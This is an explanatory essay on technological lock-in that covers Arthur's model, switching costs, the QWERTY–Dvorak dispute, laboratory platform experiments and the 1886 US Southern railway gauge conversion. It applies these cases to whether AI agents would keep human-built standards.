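# Technological lock-in, legacy systems and whether AI agents would keep human-built standards

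## How technologies become locked in, and why it matters for AI agents

Technological lock-in is a state in which people stay with a technology because switching would bring each of them more trouble and expense than benefit. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in keyboards, railways, video recorders and computers. It now matters for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. These agents write and rewrite software much faster than human programmers, but they work almost entirely within systems that people designed, from programming languages to internet protocols. Whether agents that could rebuild any protocol, language or software stack would do so depends on what keeps the existing ones in place, which is only partly the labour of rebuilding them.

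A standard is a shared specification that lets separately made things work together. For example, a nut from one factory fits a bolt from another because both factories use the same standard for screw threads. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites an estimate that a typical laptop implements between 250 and 500 compatibility standards.

Engineers separate a system's interface, the part other systems rely on, from its implementation, the machinery behind it. With a wall socket, the interface is the voltage and the shape of the holes, and the implementation is the power station and its cables. An electricity company can replace a coal plant with a wind farm and every kettle will work as before, but if it changed the shape of the holes, every household would need new plugs.

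Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on the merits of the options. For example, a country could drive on either side of the road, but once one side gets well ahead early on, it becomes the only sensible choice for later drivers. An option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A popular car is easier to own than a rare one because more garages stock its parts and know how to repair it. A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same or a compatible system. A telephone, for example, is useless if only one person has one. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) uses both the car and telephone examples to explain the economics of such effects. Switching cost is the money, time and anything else a user loses by moving to another system.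 Someone who changes email address, for example, spends an afternoon updating accounts and then misses some messages.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The best-known account of how lock-in happens is a small mathematical model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. He circulated an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

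Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, so none of them can wait. Each adopter picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. A technology's payoff is a fixed amount, which depends on the adopter's leaning, plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

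The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates the model with a numerical example in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article. A-leaning adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, while B-leaning adopters value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If x people have adopted A and y have adopted B, a B-leaning newcomer gets 8 + 0.1x from A and 10 + 0.1y from B, so A is worth more once x − y exceeds 20. At 80 adopters against 55, for instance, A is worth 16 to this newcomer and B is worth 15.5. Both types then choose A, so A's lead keeps growing and B gains no more users. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

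Before either limit, the lead moves up by one with each A-leaning arrival and down by one with each B-leaning arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on a fair coin. Such a walk is certain to reach one limit or the other in the end. The average wait follows from a short piece of algebra. If the lead is d, the next arrival makes it d + 1 or d − 1 with equal chance, and the average of the two squares is d² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by 1 per arrival on average. Lock-in comes when the lead reaches 21 in either direction, where its square is 441, so it takes 441 arrivals on average. (This assumes that a newcomer who faces an exact tie, at a lead of 20, follows their own leaning.)

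Which technology wins depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive, especially when tastes are evenly split or the returns to adoption are steep. With evenly split tastes, an early lead of 10 adopters raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%. If 55% of arrivals lean towards A instead, its chance from an even start is about 98.5%, according to the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a random walk. Raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.5 per adopter cuts that chance to 73%, because a lead of only 5 then decides the winner, often before the majority preference has had time to show.

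Arthur concluded that under increasing returns, even an observer who knows every preference and payoff cannot predict which technology will win, and the winner need not be the better one. Small subsidies also stop working as the lead grows. When A leads by 25, a subsidy of 1 on B is enough to bring B-leaning adopters back, but when A leads by 100 it takes more than 8. None of this happens under diminishing returns. The first hydroelectric dams take the best sites, so each further dam costs more and adopters move towards whichever technology is behind. The market then splits, and early accidents have no lasting effect. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market even under increasing returns if the benefit from further adoption levels off after enough people have joined.

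To show how an inferior technology could win, Arthur changed the payoffs and made all adopters alike. Technology A starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. Yet after 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people with foresight would avoid this outcome, since an owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that adopters of a new technology seldom know its future payoffs. The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard involves the same disagreement. The objection may have more force for AI agents than it had for people, because an agent that forecasts well and can bargain easily with other agents is closer to what Liebowitz and Margolis assumed than an office manager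 buying typewriters in the 1880s was.

### The three parts of switching cost

In Arthur's model, adopters choose once and never reconsider. AI agents face systems already in use, and whether they replace them depends on the cost of switching, which has three parts. Rebuild cost is the labour and computing needed to write or make the replacement. Verification cost is the work of showing that the replacement does everything the old system did, including what nobody wrote down. Coordination cost is the effort of getting many independent users to change together, or the burden of being incompatible until they do.

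Economists have made similar distinctions. Katz and Shapiro list the costs of designing a compatible product, negotiating a standard and introducing the new product. Puffert points out that railways hesitate to change their gauge unless their neighbours do too, which adds a coordination cost to the physical cost of conversion.

Of the work involved in switching technologies, verification is the easiest to underrate. *Technology Holy Wars are Coordination Problems*, an essay on programmers' disputes over rival platforms, describes how programs come to depend on unrecorded details of their environment and break when those details change. Widely used software avoids much of this decay because users soon run into each fault and someone fixes it. Automated checks catch some of the faults, but in the essay's words "the only truly end-to-end test is the end-user", and a replacement written in an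 afternoon has not yet had any users.

Unlike the other two costs, coordination cost depends on whether other agents switch too. Suppose 1,000 agents share an old standard, and each gains 0.01 from every partner it can work with, or 9.99 from all 999 partners. A new standard is worth 3 more to each agent, and rebuilding and verification are free. An agent that switches alone gains 3 but loses 9.99, a net loss of 6.99. If all 1,000 switch together, each gains 3. An adapter, a device or program that lets two incompatible standards work together, can also prevent the loss. If an adapter costs 1 and preserves every connection, an agent that switches alone gains 2 overall.

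Now add the other costs back in. The figures below are each agent's gain or loss from switching.

| | Rebuilding and verification free | Rebuilding free, verification costs 1.5 | Rebuilding costs 2, verification costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching alone | −6.99 | −8.49 | −10.49 |
| All switching together | +3 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Switching alone with an adapter | +2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

Cheap AI labour moves the agents from the right-hand column to the middle one, where a joint move and an adapter both become worthwhile. An agent that switches alone still loses more than 8, almost as much as before.

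*Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), describes a similar case from the early car industry. Before manufacturers standardised their parts in the early twentieth century, any one of them could have copied another's specifications, which were neither secret nor proprietary. Doing so alone was apparently not worthwhile, but it became worthwhile once they agreed to move together.

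### Getting everyone to move

In the example, the group can switch without all 1,000 agents agreeing at once. Suppose m others have already moved. An agent gets 3 + 0.01m by joining them and 9.99 − 0.01m by staying, so joining is better once m reaches 350. After that, the rest follow on their own. The obstacle is that each of the first 350 takes an immediate loss by moving. Even after they have moved, nobody on the new standard is better off than at the start until it has more than 700 users.

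In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner conclude that an industry cannot get stuck this way if everyone has complete information and identical preferences. Their paper and Katz and Shapiro's supply the theory behind the example. The last agent will move to the new standard if all the others have. The second-last agent knows this, so it will move if those before it have. The same reasoning extends back to the first agent, whose move leads all the others to follow. With incomplete information, this chain can fail, and the industry may keep an obsolete standard even though a better one is available.

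Farrell and Klemperer find the argument fairly convincing for two groups but much less so for many. The first mover among 1,000 has to trust that the next 349 will each accept a loss because of the same reasoning. If enough of them doubt it, the reasoning fails. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that early switchers bear an outsized share of the temporary incompatibility, which slows change, but that a switch also strands users of the old standard, which can make change come too readily.

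Whether AI agents would coordinate better than people depends largely on who runs them. Farrell and Klemperer observe that a large player can lead because its move changes everybody else's incentives. If one company runs 350 of the 1,000 agents and moves them all at once, each remaining agent gains by following and doesn't have to rely on a long chain of reasoning. If every agent has a different owner, there is no such leader. The agents can still talk, and faster than any committee of engineers, but talk settles less when the parties want different things, and rival owners may each prefer the standard that favours their own products. Farrell and Simcoe describe a trade-off between negotiating in a standards body, which reaches agreement more often, and fighting in the market, which picks a winner sooner. The delays can be very long. The fax machine dates from 1843, and by one account that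 Farrell and Klemperer cite, incompatible systems held it back until the industry agreed on a standard in the late 1970s.

When people have no leader and can't agree by talking, they tend to settle on a focal point, the option each chooses because each expects the others to choose it. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people who want to meet in New York might both go, by tradition, to Grand Central Station at noon. An established standard has the same advantage because everyone already uses it. Katz and Shapiro showed that such expectations can be self-fulfilling: if buyers expect a product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it does dominate. An AI agent choosing a message format for a stranger has good reason to pick the one that every model can already use, even if it could design a better one in seconds.

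Adapters avoid most of this need for coordination. Katz and Shapiro note that firms must adopt a common standard jointly, so any of them can veto it, while one firm can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, for example, the computer maker Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software for IBM's machines. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society as a whole, so a dominant firm may try to block adapters through the courts.

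In the example, an adapter is worth using if it costs less than 3, and AI agents that write code cheaply should lower that price. The calculation is the same for every agent, so the whole group could then migrate one by one and discard the adapters once the last had moved. But a new standard worth only 0.5 more would not justify an adapter costing 1, so the old standard would stay even though everyone would gain from a joint move. As long as some users keep the old standard, every adapter has to support it on one side, so the old interface can outlast most of the systems that originally implemented it.

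### Keeping standards and needing humans

The claim that AI agents would keep human-built standards is different from the claim that they would go on needing humans. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast that AIs would keep inherited systems is a version of the first claim. The theory of lock-in supports that claim under some conditions but gives little support to the second. In the example, each agent keeps the old standard to stay compatible with its 999 partners, and the calculation is the same whether those partners are people, company computers or copies of the same AI model. A standard can also remain in use after its creators are gone, as the Roman alphabet has.

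Conversely, AI agents might replace every protocol and programming language they inherited and still need people to run power stations and chip factories. Needing people and keeping their standards go together only where humans make up much of the network and the agents need something from them. For example, an agent might book a flight through an airline's old reservation system because the airline sells its seats there.

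Some people hope that AIs dependent on humans would have a reason of their own to keep humans safe and cooperate with them. If AIs can use and maintain the inherited standards without human help, keeping those standards gives them no such reason.

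## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over inferior standards

In theory, increasing returns can leave everyone using the worse of two technologies. Economists have debated whether this happens in practice mainly by arguing about the QWERTY keyboard. The layout dates from the 1870s and is still on almost every English-language keyboard. In 1985 an economic historian called it the wrong system and attributed its survival to history. Five years later two economists replied that there was almost no evidence of anything wrong with it.

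### Where the letters came from

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, developed the typewriter with several partners from 1867. *On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) traces how the keyboard layout changed. Sholes's first customer, in 1868, was the head of a telegraph college in Chicago. The machine had 28 piano-like keys in alphabetical order, much like those of a printing telegraph the college already used. Its early users were telegraph operators, who transcribed Morse code by ear.

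Yasuoka and Yasuoka think that several letters moved for the convenience of telegraph operators. In American Morse code, Z sounded so much like the pair SE that an operator sometimes had to wait for the next letters to tell them apart, so it helped to have S close to both Z and E. The letter I doubled as the numeral 1, and putting it near the 8 made it quicker to type the year. These explanations are inferences from surviving machines, engravings and patents, since nobody has found a note from Sholes explaining the layout.

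In 1873 the gunmaker E. Remington & Sons agreed to manufacture the machine. Remington's mechanics moved R into the top row, and Sholes insisted on a more central place for Y. The layout in use today dates from 1882, when the firm that sold Remington's typewriters swapped C with X and moved M next to N to get round another company's patents.

According to a popular story, Sholes arranged the letters to slow typists down. Parkinson (1972), in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, repeated the story while arguing for a rival layout. Yasuoka and Yasuoka point out that the first customers were telegraph operators, who had to keep up with the sender, so a deliberately slow keyboard would have been useless to them.

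A better-supported explanation is that the layout reduced jamming. Each key swung a metal bar up towards the paper from a ring of bars, and neighbouring bars tended to collide. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that two consecutive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, fell on neighbouring bars only 146 times with QWERTY. With the later Dvorak layout on the same machine, this would have happened 2,358 times.

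Yasuoka and Yasuoka doubt that Sholes arranged the bars this way, because E and R, which form the second most common letter pair in English, sat only 16 degrees apart on the ring. But the two findings are compatible. The ring held 44 bars, about 8 degrees apart, so one bar separated E from R, and a count of immediate neighbours leaves that pair out. Whether Sholes intended the result is harder to establish. Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 of the inventors' letters and other papers and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They suspect that the partners were protecting a trade secret, but the papers would also contain few references if the partners had found the layout by trial and error and thought little more about it.

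### David's case for lock-in

At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival typewriters soon appeared with mechanisms that did not jam in the same way, so they did not need QWERTY. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used a layout called "Ideal", which put DHIATENSOR in one row because those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

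In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David attributed this to the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s. Touch typists, who type without looking at the keys, learned on Remington's layout. David argued that three features of the new trade then locked QWERTY in.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system are useful only in combination. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and a typist's training was worth more if offices had the matching machine. Firms bought the machines while typists paid for their own lessons, so nobody chose the whole system. Firms also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another employer.

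David also pointed to economies of scale. Students had more reason to learn QWERTY as offices bought more QWERTY machines, and offices had more reason to buy them as more typists learned the layout. The cost of using the system therefore fell as its share grew. David compared the process to drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. As in Arthur's model, one colour eventually takes over, and the early draws have the most influence on which one it is.

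The remaining feature was quasi-irreversible investment, or spending that is hard to undo. Typists could not resell their training or cheaply retrain on another layout. Meanwhile, machines were becoming easier to convert because the newer mechanisms worked with any layout. It was therefore much easier for a manufacturer with a rival keyboard to switch to the layout typists knew than for typists to learn a new one.

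David described a market of many separate buyers and learners. Yasuoka and Yasuoka describe an event that does not fit this well. In 1893 the firm that sold Remington's machines helped found the Union Typewriter Company, which held shares in five leading manufacturers. One of them made the Caligraph, until then a rival with a different arrangement of keys. All five adopted QWERTY, and by 1898 it was the de facto standard. If Yasuoka and Yasuoka are right, a common owner settled at least part of the contest, much as one company with 350 of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example could lead the rest to follow its choice. Their account also weakens the opposite view, that QWERTY won because buyers compared the layouts and preferred it.

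David concluded that competition had led to "standardization on the wrong system". The three features explain how a layout could persist regardless of its quality, but they do not show that QWERTY is inferior. David based that claim on comparisons with a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with a colleague in the 1930s. Dvorak's supporters held most of the world's typing speed records. More importantly, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had reportedly found that retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

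### The typing trials

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reported finding "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They set out the details for general readers in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine *Reason*. Major libraries had no copy of the Navy report, and the two economists eventually got one from an organisation that promoted Dvorak. They suspected that many of those who cited the report had never read it.

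In the Navy's 1944 study, 14 typists practised on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at 32 words a minute and averaged 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who retrained on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%.

The comparison has serious flaws. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak typists, whose dexterity was well above average although they typed badly. That group may have had more room to improve. The Navy also measured the two groups' progress differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but it compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, because three people had begun with a net score of zero. Averaging raises the starting speed and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis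 calculated that averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

Dvorak also had a stake in the outcome as an owner of the patent. During the war he was a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the 1944 experiment himself.

In 1956, Strong carried out the main trial whose results favoured QWERTY, for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept practising while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill began extra training on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining and advised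 it to give its typists more QWERTY practice instead.

The table sets these trials beside two later ones that Liebowitz and Margolis describe.

| Trial | Training on Dvorak | Speed afterwards | QWERTY group for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% faster than at the start | 18 typists, measured differently |
| Strong, 1956 | Over 100 hours | Back to the old QWERTY speed | 10 matched typists, who then improved faster |
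| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster than on QWERTY | None |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of the old QWERTY speed | None |

In all the trials except the Navy study, experienced typists needed about 100 hours to break even. Studies of hand and finger movements put the difference between the layouts at only a few percentage points. IBM researchers Miller and Thomas concluded that "no alternative has shown a realistically significant advantage over the QWERTY" for general typing.

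A gain that small takes a long time to make up for the hours spent retraining. Suppose someone spends 104 hours retraining and becomes 2.6% faster, as at Western Electric. Each hour of typing then saves 0.026 hours, so recovering the 104 hours takes 4,000 hours of typing. That is about two years for a full-time typist, and eleven years for someone who types for an hour every day. The true time may be longer, because the same typists might have gained as much from 104 hours of QWERTY practice.

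These trials all involved people who already knew QWERTY, so they are weaker evidence on which layout is better for a beginner. Dvorak's supporters did have results for beginners. Time magazine reported that children at a University of Chicago school had learned to type twice as fast on the new keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak compared such pupils with high-school students elsewhere, who took different tests in classes of different lengths. That is a good reason to distrust the result, but it doesn't show which layout is better for beginners. For people who already type, the evidence is fairly clear that Dvorak's advantage is small at best.

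### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. They accepted that early events often shape later choices, but denied that this usually means a market has failed.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and does no harm. If VHS and Betamax, the two main home video formats of the late 1970s, had been equally good, it would not have mattered which one won. In second-degree path dependence, people end up with something worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they chose. For example, typewriter makers in the 1890s could not have adopted a layout that Dvorak designed four decades later. In third-degree path dependence, people fail to adopt a better option even though it is feasible and they know about it, or could have known about it when they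 chose.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, because it is the only case in which people could feasibly have done better with the knowledge they had. They count the effort of organising a joint switch when judging what was feasible. If moving every typist to a new layout would take more effort than the layout is worth, then staying with the old one is efficient, even if everyone would prefer to have started with the new one.

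David's use of the Navy figure made QWERTY a third-degree case. If retraining paid for itself in ten days and this was public knowledge, offices were losing money every year by not retraining their typists. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the investment would repay itself at least 23 times in the first year, and questioned whether employers with large typing pools would turn that down. David's point that a retrained typist might leave for another firm does not explain why employers would do so, because they would recover their money within two working weeks. A larger claimed advantage for Dvorak therefore makes it harder to explain why no large employer adopted it.

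Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that known inefficiencies tend not to last, because somebody can profit by ending them, as the owner of technology B could in Arthur's example. Dvorak's patent gave him a similar incentive, although as a professor he may not have had the money to act on it.

Taken too far, this argument rules out lock-in by definition. If every failure to switch proves that switching was not worth the cost, no standard could ever count as a mistake. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example would each gain 3 by moving together. Whether Liebowitz and Margolis would call the agents' failure to move a market failure depends on the cost of organising the move, which is often the hardest cost to measure. In a later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David argued that the critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy.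 He also described economists' resistance to historical explanations as a case of lock-in, caused by what they had already invested in other ways of thinking.

The distinction matters for AI agents because a standard that was a reasonable choice for its human users could become an avoidable mistake for the agents that inherit it. Agents that can easily design and test alternatives will discover that some standards are worse than they need to be, and agents that can easily negotiate can coordinate a switch that would have been too much trouble for people. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect such agents to replace the inherited standard.

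### Laboratory markets

Economists can't rerun the 1890s to see whether another keyboard would have won, but they can create small markets in a laboratory and give the worse product a head start. Hossain and Morgan (2009) did this with two competing platforms in *The Quest for QWERTY*. Eighty people took part in groups of four, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong.

Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. In each of 15 rounds, a player earned more on a platform if more players of the opposite type were there, and usually less if the other player of the same type was there. Only one platform was open for the first five rounds, and in many of the markets it was the worse one. In one version of the game, each player earned 9 points if all four were on the better platform and 7 if all four were on the worse one. A player alone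 on a platform earned 1. Once the whole group was on the worse platform, no player could gain by switching alone, so in theory the group could have stayed there.

Each of the 60 markets settled on a single platform, always the better one. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found the same in *Competing Matchmakers*, in further experiments where one platform was simply better than the other.

The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the first experiment did not have increasing returns in David's sense, so he was not surprised that the players avoided the bad outcome. The payoffs give his objection some support. If one player of each type moved together from the worse platform to the better one, each still earned 7. Two players could therefore start a migration without losing anything, whereas each of the first 350 movers in the 1,000-agent example takes a loss. Players could also change platforms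 each round without learning anything new, so the experiment lacked the quasi-irreversible investment in David's account.

A later experiment showed that the result was fragile. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, first repeated Hossain and Morgan's game with Norwegian students and got much the same outcome. They then raised a single payoff. A player on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type, but without the rival of the same type, now earned 19 points instead of 8. In theory this should not matter, for two reasons. The arrangement cannot last, because the rival, alone on the other platform with 1 point, would earn 7 by joining the others. The change also leaves each player's best response to the others as it was.

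Yet players coordinated on the better platform much less often once the payoffs changed. When the worse platform had opened first, the better one attracted less than 30% of choices in the last ten rounds, compared with more than 80% for most of that time under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat choices that had earned them many points, so they kept returning to the worse platform after occasionally earning 19 points there. They also found that a head start for the worse platform lowered the chance of a player choosing the better one by about 10 percentage points, which contradicts Hossain and Morgan.

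Even so, these groups did not get stuck in the way David described. In the last set of rounds, 27% of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland noted that the groups never settled on the worse platform. Their result is better evidence that groups can fail to agree on a standard than that they lock in a bad one. It also suggests that how players learn matters as much as the payoffs. AI agents that work through the whole payoff table may behave differently from students who go back to whatever worked last time.

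### Finger training and software agents

If the best alternative is only a few percent better, a standard's survival is little evidence for or against lock-in. People would keep QWERTY whether they were trapped by it or found no alternative worth 100 hours of practice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a standard that has a clearly better rival or one that its users eventually abandoned.

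Computers have also made the choice of keyboard layout mostly an individual matter. The Apple IIc, which was on sale when David wrote, had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, and any modern computer can do the same in software. A document has no trace of the layout its author used, since the computer turns each keystroke into a character before anyone else sees it. In the terms used earlier, the layout is now part of the implementation, and the characters are the interface. A Dvorak typist can therefore work with QWERTY colleagues without an additional adapter.

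*The Dvorak Keyboard*, an MIT web page on the layout, lists the time needed to relearn typing and the need to change the setting on every other computer they use as worries that still put people off. Changing the settings is a small coordination problem. Relearning is a kind of rebuilding, but of a person's habits, and each typist can decide to do it without waiting for anyone else.

Software agents don't need retraining to switch keyboard layouts, because they produce characters without using fingers. They also have no reason to replace QWERTY, since a better layout would save them nothing. QWERTY will probably last as long as people type on keyboards, whatever the agents do, so its survival would be poor evidence that agents keep human standards in general. An AI model's closest equivalent to a typist's skill is its familiarity with the programming languages and formats in its training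 data.

The other two features in David's account apply fully to agents. A message format is useful to an agent only if the recipient can read it, and it becomes more useful as more agents adopt it, as a QWERTY machine did when more typists learned the layout. Agents may lack the costly, hard-to-reverse investment that kept typists on QWERTY. Without it, agents could still be slow to leave a shared standard, but only because each was waiting for the others to switch.

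## Railway track gauge and the two-day conversion of 1886

The history of railways can show what it takes to end a lock-in, unlike that of QWERTY, which typists never left in large numbers. Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the two rails, and a train built for one gauge can't run on another unless the two are almost the same. In 1886, railway companies in the US South changed the gauge of about 13,000 miles of track in two days. Australia's governments agreed on a common gauge in 1921, but no direct line of that gauge linked Melbourne and Adelaide until 1995.

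The Southern companies narrowed their track from 5 feet to match the rest of the country, where the standard was 4 feet 8.5 inches. They benefited from joining a larger network, not from a better design. Most railway engineers today would prefer a gauge wider than that standard, though they would expect only a small gain.

### How the regional gauges formed

In *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, Puffert traces the standard gauge to mining railways near Newcastle, England. The engineer George Stephenson reused their gauge of 4 feet 8 inches for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, and added half an inch to give the wheels more room. American engineers visited the line and copied its methods, but some copied the gauge only roughly. In 1832, New York's railroad commissioners recommended "about five feet". By then American builders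 had introduced four gauges between 4 feet 8.5 inches and 5 feet.

Later builders usually matched the gauge of nearby lines, so a single early choice could spread across a region. In Ohio, the promoters of one railway bought a locomotive from a cancelled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and laid their track at 4 feet 10 inches to fit it. Their line grew into the state's main network. In the South, most of the first lines used 4 feet 8.5 inches, but none expanded much. The 5-foot line from Charleston did expand, and connecting lines extended its gauge to the Mississippi by 1857. The South had more than 7,000 miles of 5-foot track by 1861, according to Invention & Technology's *One Gauge*.

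Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, adapted Arthur's model to explain this pattern. In Arthur's version, adopters care how many people use each technology overall, whereas a railway company cares mainly about the neighbours with which it exchanges trains. Puffert simulated railways as cells on a grid, each choosing a gauge according to its own preference and the gauges around it. The simulations typically ended with a standard in each region and several gauges across the continent. The gauge that won in each region depended on the preferences of the first few lines and the order of construction.

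By the mid-1860s, the eastern half of North America had nine such regions. To measure how divided the network was, Puffert calculated the average share of it that a train could reach without a change of gauge. If one gauge has 60% of the track and another has 40%, for example, the average is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The North American average was 18% in 1865. It rose to 42% in 1870, mainly because new links joined three separate areas of standard gauge, and to 90% in 1890.

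### Breaks of gauge and early adapters

A place where two gauges meet is called a break of gauge. In the 1850s, each one delayed a shipment by a full day while workers moved the freight between trains by hand and crane. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, describes bogie exchange, which had become the most common adapter by the 1870s. A steam hoist lifted each car off its bogies, the frames that carry the wheels, and workers rolled bogies of the other gauge underneath. This took a few minutes per car, but a whole train could wait much longer. The mismatched cars also had to run slowly, damaged the track and sometimes risked tipping over on curves.

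One Southern company, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent $32,365 on its breaks of gauge in 1884, about three and a half times its net income that year. Roughly half went on running the hoists and the rest on clerks and labourers. The figure excludes the cost of delays and the business lost when customers sent freight by other routes.

Dual-gauge track has a third rail so that trains of two gauges can share a line. The gauges must differ by at least several inches, or the two rails on one side will not fit next to each other. For very small differences, some railways used cars with extra-wide wheel treads, but these cars swayed and damaged the track. The South's gauge differed from the standard by 3.5 inches, which was too much for wide treads and probably too little for a third rail.

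Variable-gauge axles let a train's wheels move closer together or further apart. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway, which used a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, began testing adjustable wheels in 1869 to compete for American traffic. They did not work well, and the company started converting its track in 1872. Some Spanish trains now use the same principle successfully, changing gauge as they roll slowly through a special section of track.

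### The conversion of the South

Apart from scattered narrow-gauge lines, the South was the only large region of the United States still outside the standard-gauge network by the early 1880s. A few companies on its edges then converted on their own. The Illinois Central changed its 548-mile line to New Orleans in 1881, and the Mobile and Ohio changed 493 miles in 1885. Each conversion created new breaks of gauge inside the South and put competing routes at a disadvantage.

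Most of the remaining companies already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which formed in 1875 after a series of price wars. The cartel set freight rates and gave each carrier on a shared route a fixed share of the traffic. Members had to deposit 20% of their revenue in advance, and the cartel used this money to compensate carriers that received less than their share.

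At the cartel's annual convention in July 1885, the railways agreed to convert the following year. They met again on 2 and 3 February 1886 to settle the details. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches because trains could pass freely between that and the standard gauge. The Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection to the north, also used it. In the following weeks, crews prepared by loosening the track and altering some of the locomotives and cars.

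Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over the next day and a half, teams along each line moved one rail three inches inwards and refastened it. Trains were running again by the evening of 1 June. Companies converted another 1,500 miles of branch lines and sidings within a few days, although work on the rolling stock went on for months. The share of Southern track compatible with the standard rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

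Gross puts the minimum total cost at about $1.2 million, or roughly $92 a mile, by extrapolating from the accounts of the Louisville and Nashville, the South's largest railway. Puffert estimates $150 a mile for track and equipment. Both figures are far below the $1,066 a mile that one Midwestern company spent on its track alone in 1871. The Cincinnati company's conversion cost about 1.6 times its annual spending on breaks of gauge, so the work paid for itself in about 19 months.

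Rebuilding was cheap because the roadbed, which accounts for most of a railway's cost, could stay as it was. Verifying that the conversion would work cost even less, because the rest of the country had been running trains on almost the same gauge for decades and the Illinois Central had shown how to convert a long line. The remaining difficulty was coordinating the conversion.

Gross uses a model of two connected railways to show why coordination mattered. One runs south from the border of the standard-gauge network, and the other continues from there to a larger market. If only the border railway converts, the break in gauge moves to the far end of its line, and freight for the larger market must still cross it. If only the interior railway converts, that freight must cross two breaks. The route has no break only if both convert. When conversion costs the border railway more than it would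 save by converting alone, either both railways converting or neither converting is a stable outcome.

The cartel gave the companies a place to agree on the first outcome. Gross argues that it also gave them a reason to pay for it, because cartel prices let them keep the savings from conversion. If two rival routes had both converted and then competed on price, their rates would have fallen by as much as their costs, leaving nothing to cover the expense.

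The cartel explains the speed of the change better than the change itself. The Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio converted without belonging to it, and other regions had already converted in stages. Gross accepts that the South might have done the same, though later and perhaps on a smaller scale.

### Who gained from the new gauge

Gross measured the effect using the cartel's monthly traffic records, which cover merchandise shipped between 1883 and 1890 on 52 routes from four Northern ports to 13 Southern destinations. Goods could travel all the way by rail, or by steamship to a Southern port and then by train. The sea route avoided the breaks of gauge, so steamship traffic served as a comparison. A break added the same cost to a short journey as to a long one, so removing it should have mattered most on short routes.

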